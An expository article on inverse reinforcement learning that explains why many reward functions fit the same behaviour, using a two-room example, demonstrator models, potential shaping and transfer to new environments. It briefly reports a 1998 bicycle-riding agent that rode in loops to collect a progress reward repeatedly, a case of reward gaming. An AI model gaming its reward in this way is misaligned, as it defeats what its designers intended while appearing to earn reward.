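# Why the same behaviour can imply different rewards: identifying and comparing the reward functions of humans and robots

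## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent may be a driver, a physician or a mouse in a maze. IRL methods express what it wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent takes. Roboticists use IRL to teach machines from human examples, and economists and biologists use it, or similar methods, to study people and animals. The central difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A robot can therefore copy a person perfectly and still have a different reward, and the difference can go unnoticed until circumstances change.

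### States, actions and returns

IRL takes its terms from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns the step a number, which may depend on the starting state s, the action a and the next state s′. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. Other authors let the reward depend only on the state and the action, or on the state alone, which leaves fewer candidate reward functions.

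An example with two rooms can show much of what goes wrong. A mover starts in room X and can either wait, which keeps it where it is, or cross, which takes it from X to Y. The door does not open from Y's side, so in Y both actions leave the mover there. The trip reward gives 1 for each move from X to Y, and the stay reward gives 1 for each step that begins and ends in Y. Both give 0 for all other steps.

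An agent that plans ahead cares about its return, the sum of its rewards with each later one scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the two rooms, γ is 0.5, so a reward of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

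Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where E averages over the next states that the dynamics allow. Averaging V over the possible starting states gives J(π), the expected return of the whole policy π. Ranking all policies by J yields the policy ordering, and any policy at the top of it is optimal.

Under the trip reward, crossing at once earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards, so the return is 1. Under the stay reward, crossing at once earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, so the return is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which is also 1. Under either reward, waiting one step before crossing halves the return, and never crossing gives a return of 0. Going to Y at once is therefore the best policy under both rewards. The two rewards also give the same return for every policy the mover could follow from X, and an observer who sees it walk through the door cannot tell which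 reward it has.

Regret puts a price on having the wrong policy. It is the return lost, judged by one reward function, by following a policy chosen for another:

regret = J(π₁) − J(π₂)

Here J is calculated with the reward used for evaluation, π₁ is the best policy for that reward, and π₂ is the policy chosen for the other reward. Behind the locked door, the regret between the trip reward and the stay reward is zero, whichever one is used for evaluation. A mover that waited one step before crossing would lose 0.5 under either reward.

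### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a good policy. It suits chess well, because a win can be scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Most tasks have no such scoring rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats the older example of cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows quite what reward to write down. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well and looks for a reward that would explain it.

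The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this inverse problem in 1998. According to an entry on the online forum LessWrong, his reasons included that people and animals have no reward function that anyone can inspect directly, and that a machine that learns a task from a demonstration may benefit from learning the demonstrator's reward in the process. Russell also recognised, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch pointed out in 2021, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify a single reward.

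*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and offers three algorithms for choosing among them. Two need the whole policy, while the other needs only a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Ng and Russell called the problem of many rewards fitting the same policy degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

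Behaviour cloning avoids the difficulty of identifying a reward by training a policy to predict what the expert would do in each state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with IRL, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has some expert routes to learn from. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no example to follow at a junction the expert never visited. Small errors make this worse, because each one can take the robot further from the situations in its training data. An IRL method could learn instead that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and the robot could apply that preference to streets it has never seen. The textbook also points out that a policy that is best for the expert may not be best for a robot with different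 dynamics or capabilities.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can work at scale. Rawat and Rust's survey describes a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, which Google Maps researchers fitted by IRL to 110 million trips. The model's recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

Economists separately developed a similar method, dynamic discrete choice, which also infers preferences from sequences of decisions. They use it mainly to predict what people will do under unprecedented conditions. For instance, Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little for past behaviour alone to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a group of economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and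 then simulated alternatives. The economists found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

All of these benefits depend on inferring a reward that still holds when conditions change. Suppose someone fits a handle to Y's side of the door. A mover with the trip reward now goes back and forth, because it must return to X before it can get another 1, while a mover with the stay reward remains in Y. If a robot had watched the stay mover behind the locked door and inferred the trip reward, its mistake would not have been visible until the handle was fitted.

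### Three models of a demonstrator

The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour the learner observes. To infer the demonstrator's reward, the learner must assume something about how that reward produces behaviour. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) find that most IRL algorithms rely on one of three such assumptions.

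An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. If Q⋆ is the Q-function of an optimal policy, then

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) = max Q⋆(s, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. A single lapse refutes the model, which makes it a poor fit for people.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but cheap ones more often than costly ones:

π(a | s) = exp(βA⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(βA⋆(s, a′))

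The sum runs over the available actions, and A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s) is the advantage, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one. β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. When β is near zero, the demonstrator chooses almost at random, and as β grows, its behaviour approaches optimality. Oddly, the demonstrator can err at every step but values each action as if all its later actions will be optimal.

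The maximum causal entropy demonstrator does allow for its own randomness. It maximises its return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are, and its policy has a similar form:

π(a | s) = exp(βQsoft(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQsoft(s, a′))

The difference lies in Qsoft, which satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

Qsoft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) log Σ exp(βQsoft(s′, a′))]

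The logarithm of a sum of exponentials serves as the value of the next state. This smoothed maximum is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, divided by β. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives both formulas from the entropy bonus, with β set to 1. Kang also proves that this demonstrator behaves exactly like one from the economists' models, which always picks the best action but has random reasons that the observer cannot see. Randomness in the data may therefore mean that the agent randomises on purpose, or that it is perfectly rational and knows something the observer does not. The observer cannot determine which from any record of states and actions.

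In the locked rooms, a noisy demonstrator reveals no more about its reward than a perfect one, even though mistakes can show which errors a demonstrator minds most. With β = 2, the Boltzmann-rational mover crosses from X with probability 0.73 at each step under both the trip reward and the stay reward. The maximum causal entropy mover crosses with probability 0.77, again under both. It is slightly more likely to leave because both actions are equally good in Y, so it can be as random as it likes there without losing reward. An observer who knew β could use these probabilities to help tell the two kinds of mover apart, but not to tell which reward either has.

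Skalse and Abate regard all three models as simplifications that in effect assume an agent is optimal apart from noise. They cite evidence that human data differ observably from data generated by such models. People also make systematic errors that none of the three models describes.

### Whose reward?

It helps to distinguish the human reward, the robot reward, and the person's belief about the robot reward. The human reward expresses what the person wants. The robot reward is the one the robot has learned or been given. The person's belief about the robot reward can be wrong.

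How the human's and robot's rewards relate depends on the setting. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which both players receive the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is. The robot's reward here is an estimate that can be right or wrong. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) does not assume a true reward. It gives the person and the robot their own rewards and examines what happens if the robot's moves towards the person's.

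A person's belief about a robot's reward matters because people have to anticipate robots and correct them. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) treats the way people form this belief as IRL, with the robot as the demonstrator and the person as the observer. The same behaviour can still fit different rewards. A self-driving car on an empty highway keeps to its lane and the speed limit however it trades efficiency against distance from other cars, so a passenger learns nothing about that trade-off. The passenger learns much more when the car speeds up to merge in front of another one.

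Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, start from the teacher's side. Someone who wants to teach a robot efficiently has to know where the robot's understanding falls short. One of the tests they propose asks a person to demonstrate the best behaviour under the robot reward, and scores the answer by regret as a share of the best possible return:

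score = 1 − (best return − return of the person's demonstration) / best return

The two-room example shows a limit of this test. Suppose the robot has the trip reward but the person believes it has the stay reward. When asked for the best behaviour behind the locked door, the person crosses at once and scores a perfect 1 despite being wrong about the reward. The test would expose the mistake only if the door opened from both sides.

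### Why the two rewards come apart

A robot that learns from a person can end up with a different reward for three reasons.

The rewards may be equivalent in the environment where the robot watched, as the trip and stay rewards are. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguity from harmful ambiguity. Doubling every reward is harmless because it only changes the units, so the agent makes the same decisions in every environment. The ambiguity is harmful when two rewards produce the same behaviour in one environment but would produce different behaviour in another. Observing the agent in more environments can reduce this second kind.

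The robot may also not know how the person plans. A mover that stays in X might like X, or it might want to be in Y but not have worked out that the door opens. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study agents whose rationality is unknown and conclude that even observing an agent's complete policy cannot settle such questions.

Finally, the person and the robot may differ in what they can do, know or notice. A robot that misjudges which options a person has will misinterpret the person's choice. In the simulations of *I Know What You Meant* (2020), robots that overestimated the person's options became risk-seeking, and robots that underestimated them became risk-averse. A person may also choose a reward for the robot while mistaken about the task or the robot's abilities. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) shows that there may then be no single reward that produces what the person expects both under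 those mistaken beliefs and in reality. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) points out that people act on the features of a situation that they perceive, while the robot interprets their actions through its own features. If the stay mover likes Y for its warmth and the robot has no thermometer, the robot will have to attribute the choice to something else.

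## Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

The trip reward and the stay reward give 1 for different steps, but behind the locked door a short calculation turns one into the other. This calculation is a reward transformation, an operation that changes the reward function but not the behaviour that follows from it. If a transformation never changes what an observer sees, the observer cannot tell the original reward from the altered one, however much they watch. A complete list of such transformations therefore describes everything about the reward that the data cannot determine. Skalse and colleagues worked out these lists for the main kinds of data that reward-learning algorithms use. They assumed unlimited data and a learner with a correct model of the demonstrator, so a real learner will usually face more ambiguity than the lists show.

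### Constants and units

Any constant reward, like the zero reward, fits every behaviour. If each step earns c, every policy has the same return, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). Amin and Singh show that further experiments can never rule out a constant reward, because an agent that is indifferent to what it does may happen to do exactly what the observer saw. An algorithm that always classified indifferent agents correctly would therefore have to classify some agents with preferences as indifferent. For this reason, Amin and Singh's definition of successful identification lets the algorithm output anything when the agent's reward is constant.

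Skalse and colleagues exclude constant rewards by assuming that an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. Under this assumption, a mover with a constant reward would sometimes wait in X, so an observer who never sees it wait can rule that reward out. People with fixed habits violate the assumption, but this does little harm to planning because the learned reward still does not make any bad action optimal.

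Adding a constant to an existing reward at every step does not change how policies rank, provided the agent cannot influence how long the episode lasts. In the two rooms, adding 1 to every step adds 2 to every return. Amin and Singh describe the addition as background reward that the agent gets for free. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, includes the condition about episode length, because without it the ranking can change. Suppose the episode ended as soon as the mover entered Y. Under the trip reward, crossing at once would be best, with a return of 1. Adding 2 to every step would raise that return to 3, but waiting in X for ever would earn 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, so the mover would never leave.

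Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

R′(s, a, s′) = c · R(s, a, s′), with c > 0

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant scales every return by the same factor, so the policy ordering stays the same. Amin and Singh combine scaling with adding a constant to show that an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves in every environment like an agent with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

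For a noisy demonstrator, scale does affect behaviour. β multiplies the advantage in the Boltzmann formula, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β. Behind the locked door, a Boltzmann-rational mover with β = 2 crosses from X with probability 0.73 under the trip reward and 0.88 when that reward is doubled. An observer who knows β can recover the scale, but one who doesn't cannot tell whether the mover cares a great deal or makes few mistakes.

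### Potential shaping

Potential shaping grew out of attempts to make reinforcement learning faster. Engineers often add rewards for partial progress, but these can backfire. In 1998 Randlov and Alstrom described an agent that was rewarded for moving towards its goal while learning to ride a bicycle. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified additions that cannot cause this. Take any potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. Then add to each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

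R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions to the return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the next, and the same happens at every later state. After n steps only the two ends are left:

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so the return of an endless trajectory changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. The agent does not choose its starting state, so it cannot gain from the added rewards by riding in circles or otherwise. V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same. If the task has terminal states, where the episode ends, their potential must be zero.

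Suppose the door now opens from Y's side too, so that crossing takes the mover from either room to the other. Giving Y a potential of 2 and X a potential of 0 changes the trip reward as follows:

| Step | Trip reward | Shaped trip reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| X to Y | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Y to X | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Stay in Y | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 |

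Under the original trip reward, the best policy is to cross every time. Its values satisfy V(X) = 1 + 0.5V(Y) and V(Y) = 0.5V(X), which gives V(X) = 4/3 and V(Y) = 2/3. Under the shaped reward, the equations are V(X) = 2 + 0.5V(Y) and V(Y) = −2 + 0.5V(X), which gives V(X) = 4/3 and V(Y) = −4/3. Shaping leaves the value of X unchanged and lowers the value of Y by 2, which is Y's potential.

Crossing is still the best action in both rooms, even though crossing from Y now gives an immediate reward of −2 and staying gives −1. A mover that stays for one step is still in Y afterwards, so staying is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−4/3) = −5/3, while crossing is worth −4/3. The difference of 1/3 is the same as before the shaping.

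The cancellation works only if the γ in the formula is the agent's discount factor. Suppose a mover with a discount factor of 0.2 received the shaped reward in the table. It would cross to Y and stay there, because staying forever gives a total discounted reward of −1.25, while every plan that starts by leaving gives at most −1.65. With the original trip reward, the same mover would keep going back and forth.

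With the door locked, a potential of −2 on Y turns the trip reward into the stay reward. Moving from X to Y now earns 1 + 0.5 × (−2) − 0 = 0, and a step spent in Y earns 0 + 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 1. Waiting in X still earns 0. The two rewards differ only for moving from Y to X, where the shaped trip reward gives 2 and the stay reward gives 0, but the locked door makes that move impossible. Since X has a potential of 0 and the mover starts there, every policy has the same return under both rewards.

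If someone fitted a handle to Y's side of the door, shaping would still not change behaviour, and a mover with the shaped trip reward would go back and forth just like one with the original. The trip and stay rewards would lead to different behaviour because they differ in the reward for leaving Y, which nobody could infer from behaviour while the door was locked.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than scaling or potential shaping may make a bad policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. An observer who watches an agent in one known environment does know more, and some further changes to the reward make no difference to behaviour in that environment.

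### Changes that depend on the environment

S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the action's expected reward the same. In the notation of Skalse and colleagues, S′ is the random next state, and R₁ and R₂ are related in this way if

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)] for every s and a

Suppose the door in X sticks half the time. The trip reward gives the mover 1 for getting through and 0 for failing, an average of 0.5. A reward that gives 0 for getting through and 1 for failing has the same average. The Bellman equation uses only the average, so every Q-value is the same under both rewards. However long an observer watched the mover, they could not tell which of the two rewards it had, and only a change in how often the door sticks could help them.

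Impossible steps have probability zero and do not affect the average, so S'-redistribution also allows any change to their rewards, including the leftover entry for moving from Y to X behind the locked door. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, S'-redistribution is no longer possible. Potential shaping is still largely possible, and in a deterministic environment it is fully possible because the state and action determine the next state.

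An optimal demonstrator leaves more room still, because its policy shows which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues call a change that keeps the same actions optimal an optimality-preserving transformation. It requires a function Ψ, which serves as the new value function, such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ can be any function of the state. Once someone has chosen it, the equality fixes the expected reward of the best actions, and the expected rewards of all the others can be as low as they like.

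For instance, in the open rooms under the trip reward, crossing is the only optimal action in either room. With Ψ set to zero, crossing must earn 0 and waiting can earn any negative amount, say −1 in X and −100 in Y. The best policy is still to cross every time, but the policy ordering is different. Under the trip reward, a mover that crosses once and then stays in Y has a return of 1, and a mover that never leaves X has a return of 0. Under the new reward, their returns are −100 and −2. A robot with this reward would do well if it found the best policy, but it could choose the worse of two imperfect ones.

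### Steps that never happen

The reward can also vary freely on steps that the demonstrator never has the chance to take. Skalse and colleagues call this masking. The number of steps it covers depends on the demonstrator. Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy demonstrators sometimes take every available action, so they eventually visit every state reachable from the start. For them, only the rewards of unreachable steps are completely free. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) likewise finds that, for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, the reward can take any value in a state that the demonstrator never visits.

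An optimal demonstrator may avoid places that it could easily reach. Suppose X had another door, leading to a room Z with no way out, and the mover always went straight to Y. An observer could suppose that each step in Z earns 100. Being in Z would then be worth 200, or 100 after one step of discounting. Crossing to Y has a return of 1 under the trip reward, so the mover's behaviour is still optimal if the reward for stepping into Z is below −99. The reward inside Z can be almost anything, as long as the reward for entering is low enough to keep Z worse than Y.

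### What each kind of data determines

These transformations are enough to describe most of what Skalse and colleagues found. In the table, a fragment is a finite sequence of steps that can begin in any state, and a whole trajectory begins in a starting state and never ends.

| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Q-function | S'-redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | S'-redistribution and potential shaping |
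| Optimal policy that takes every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state; any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; any change to unreachable steps |
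| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; any change to impossible steps; more in some environments |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to unreachable steps |

A Q-function determines almost everything, because the Bellman equation also works in reverse:

E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[V(S′)]

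The right-hand side gives the expected reward of each action, and only how that reward divides among the possible next states remains unknown. An observer rarely sees a Q-function, but the result is still useful because the policies in the table all follow from Q-functions, so they must leave the reward at least as ambiguous.

The two noisy policies lose the level of the Q-values and keep the differences. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator,

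Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, b) = (1/β) log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)]

For the mover with β = 2 that crosses with probability 0.73, the formula gives a difference of 0.5, which equals the return the mover loses by waiting. Potential shaping shifts every Q-value in a state by the same amount, so these differences do not change. The same argument holds for the maximum causal entropy policy, with Qsoft in place of Q⋆. Scaling the reward would change the differences, so it is not one of the changes that leave either policy the same when β is known.

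Economists had a version of this result two decades earlier. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that choices in a dynamic discrete choice model determine the reward up to a potential that depends only on the state. They assumed that the dynamics and discount factor were known and that the reward depended only on the state and action, so S'-redistribution does not appear in their result.

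One of the rewards that fit simply restates the behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the policy, log π(a | s), always fits when β is 1. For other values of β, the logarithm is divided by β. For the maximum causal entropy mover behind the locked door, with β = 2, this reward is −0.13 for crossing from X, −0.74 for waiting there and −0.35 for either action in Y. It comes from the trip reward by potential shaping, with the mover's soft value of each room as the potential. A mover with this reward would have no reason to look ahead, because the soft value of every state is zero. It would still behave exactly like a mover that plans its trip to Y, so a perfect fit to the data is not evidence that an algorithm has found what the demonstrator wanted.

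The theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover environments with finitely many states and actions, while a robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result for maximum causal entropy demonstrators to continuous spaces. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps, no discounting, and rewards that depend on the time, the state and the action. Two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when, at each time t, their difference has the form

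ψₜ(s) − E[ψₜ₊₁(S′)]

except on steps that have probability zero. This is potential shaping with the sign reversed and a potential ψ that can change over time, ending at zero after the last step. The exception takes the place of unreachable steps. If an arm's position varies continuously, the chance of its passing through one exact point at a given moment is normally zero, so the reward at that point can be anything. The exception is also the same for every reward. A maximum causal entropy policy leaves no action out, so all such demonstrators agree on which sets of trajectories have probability zero.

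Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. They show that changing the weights in a given direction leaves behaviour the same exactly when the demonstrator's optimal value, as a function of the weights, has no curvature in that direction. These directions do not depend on the weights, so a designer who knows the dynamics can check whether a set of features leaves any ambiguity without knowing the demonstrator's reward.

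### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

Some reward-learning methods show a person two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. The usual model assumes that the person judges by return and makes more mistakes when the returns are close:

P(ζ₂ preferred to ζ₁) = exp(βG(ζ₂)) / [exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))]

Here ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the two pieces of behaviour. If the person sees the same pair many times and prefers ζ₂ with frequency p, the learner can solve for the difference:

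G(ζ₂) − G(ζ₁) = (1/β) log [p / (1 − p)]

A learner can infer less about the reward from a person who never makes mistakes. Suppose a judge compares a single step with a fragment that has no steps, whose return is zero. With β = 2, a noisy judge prefers a step with a reward of 1 in 88 per cent of trials and a step with a reward of 3 in 99.8 per cent. The learner can calculate the exact reward from either frequency. A noiseless judge would always prefer the step, whether its reward was 1 or 3, so the learner would know only that the reward is positive.

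Comparisons of this kind can also distinguish the trip reward from the stay reward, which behaviour behind the locked door could not do. A noisy judge with the trip reward is indifferent between a step spent in Y and no step, so it picks each half the time. A noisy judge with the stay reward picks the step in 88 per cent of trials. Comparisons of whole trajectories from X would not distinguish the two, because each of those trajectories has the same return under both rewards.

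Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the Boltzmann form of the noise and on unlimited data. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of a difference. The most informative questions are also odd to ask a person, who may have no clear idea whether one step in a room is better than nothing.

How much noiseless comparisons determine about a reward depends on the environment. Suppose a single room has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1.5. With γ = 0.5, taking the lower-reward action twice gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the same as taking the other action once. A noiseless judge would report a tie, which fixes the ratio between the two rewards and leaves only the overall scale unknown. In an environment where only one possible step has a nonzero reward, there is no such tie, and any positive reward for that step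 gives the same comparisons.

When outcomes are uncertain, a robot can't plan from a ranking of trajectories alone, because it also needs to know how much better one is than another. Suppose a person ranks three trajectories as good, middling and bad, and the robot must choose between the middling one for certain and an even chance of the good or the bad one. If the good trajectory has a return of 10 and the bad one 0, the gamble has an expected return of 5. The gamble is then worse than a middling return of 6 but better than one of 4, and the ranking is the same in both cases. Asking the person to compare gambles would supply the missing information. Skalse and colleagues use the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern to show that such choices determine the return of every whole trajectory up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

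### When the ambiguity matters

A learner often does not need the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether a kind of data is good enough for a particular use. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the user wants to calculate from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

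Data pass this test when all the rewards they cannot separate give the same answer. The mover's choices behind the locked door pass if the user wants the best policy for those same rooms, but fail if the user wants to know how much being in Y is worth, because the value of Y is 0 under the trip reward and 2 under the stay reward.

The same test ranks kinds of data by ambiguity. If two rewards that agree on f always agree on g, then f is no more ambiguous than g. Anything calculated from f is at least as ambiguous as f, so no later processing can restore information that the data lack. The trajectories of optimal policies are among the most ambiguous kinds of data. This makes them a poor source of information about rewards, but it also means that a robot that only needs to produce them can tolerate most mistakes about the reward. Every kind of data in the table except noiseless comparisons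 is good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the learner collected it.

In practice, a robot may not find an optimal policy, so its reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Skalse and colleagues left open which changes to a reward preserve the ordering of all policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) later showed that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling.

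These changes preserve the ordering of policies by expected return, J. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that S'-redistribution leaves the J of every policy unchanged, and that potential shaping shifts every policy's J by the same constant. Scaling multiplies every policy's J by the same positive factor.

Counting dimensions shows that no other changes preserve the ordering. If two rewards rank all policies alike, their expected returns satisfy J₁ = aJ₂ + b for some positive a. Scaling the second reward by a, then shaping it with a potential of −b on the starting states, gives it the same expected return as the first for every policy. If we ignore differences due to S'-redistribution, the rewards whose expected returns match those of a given reward for every policy form a space with one dimension fewer than the number of states.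 Potentials that average zero over the starting states form a space of the same dimension, so shaping accounts for every such reward. In the two rooms, the only dimension is the potential of Y.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that an algorithm that correctly assumes a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator will, with enough data, learn a reward with the right policy ordering. Data from an optimal demonstrator do not guarantee this, as the reward of −100 for waiting in Y illustrates.

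Some kinds of data can't be ranked against each other, because each reveals changes that the other misses. With the sticking door, exact returns of whole trajectories would show whether the mover is rewarded for getting through or for failing, but they would miss a potential on Y. Q-values would reveal the potential but miss the swap between success and failure. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. They also find that most kinds of data have similar gaps when the environment stays fixed, and suggest observing the demonstrator in more than one environment.

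## What a second environment reveals

Once someone fits a handle to Y's side of the door, the trip reward and the stay reward lead to different behaviour, and mistaking one for the other lowers the return. The mover still starts in X, and γ is still 0.5. The table gives the return of each reward's best policy under both rewards.

| Policy | Return under the trip reward | Return under the stay reward |
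|---|---|---|
| Go back and forth | 4/3 | 0 |
| Cross once and stay in Y | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a person has the stay reward, and a robot that watched them behind the locked door has learned the trip reward. The robot goes back and forth and never spends a whole step in Y, so it earns none of the return of 1 that the person could have had. If instead the person has the trip reward and the robot has learned the stay reward, the loss is only 1/3, because the robot still makes the first crossing.

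More data from behind the locked door would not have prevented either mistake, because the reward for moving from Y to X would still be unknown. Once the handle is in place, a mover that otherwise has the stay reward leaves Y if the reward for moving is above 1.5 and stays if it is below. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on the value its learning algorithm happened to assign to that move.

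### When the dynamics change

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any true reward and any two sets of dynamics, one for the place where the robot learns and one for the place where it works. We can choose any expected reward for each state-action pair whose outcome probabilities differ between the two places. Some reward function will have exactly those expected values where the robot works and still perfectly fit the Q-function from where it learned.

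When the door sticks half the time, for example, a reward of −10 for getting through and 11 for failing has the same average as the true trip reward, 0.5, so no observer could rule it out. If someone oils the door so that it opens nine times in ten, the trip reward's average rises to 0.9, but the other reward's average falls to 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 11 = −7.9, and a robot with that reward would never leave X.

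A sensible algorithm would be unlikely to choose −10 and 11, but that would reflect a built-in bias towards small values, not the data. The theorem also applies to anything determined by a Q-function, including the behaviour of all three standard demonstrators. Even a slight difference in dynamics is enough for the theorem to apply, and Skalse and colleagues point out that robots often learn in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's.

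*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies the same failure when a person writes the reward down instead of demonstrating it. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for those terrains, tests it on them, and then sends the robot to a place that also has lava. The robot would have behaved the same way in her tests whatever her reward implied about lava, so the tests could not reveal the omission.

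Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence of what she wants, and to remember where she tested it. If a trajectory ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and the true reward gives them weights w\*, the probability that the engineer writes down weights w is taken to be

P(w | w\*) ∝ exp(β E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

where E averages over the trajectories that a robot with weights w would follow in the training environment. A robot that applies Bayes' rule to this formula learns a good deal about grass and nothing about lava. It then plans for the worst reward among those it still considers plausible.

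This robot learned to avoid lava in simulated grids, although its training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target. Lava appeared in 5 per cent of the test squares, and the robot often avoided it even with no lava detector and only raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar terrains.

A robot this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as carefully. It also needs a common reference point for all the candidate rewards, because adding the same amount to every step of one candidate does not change that candidate's best policy but can change which candidate is the worst. Of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features of the training behaviour worked best. To learn what the engineer thinks of lava, the robot still needs evidence from an environment that contains it.

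### Choosing environments for the demonstrator

Amin and Singh call the harmless kind of ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, representational unidentifiability. They call the harmful kind experimental unidentifiability because the right experiments can remove it.

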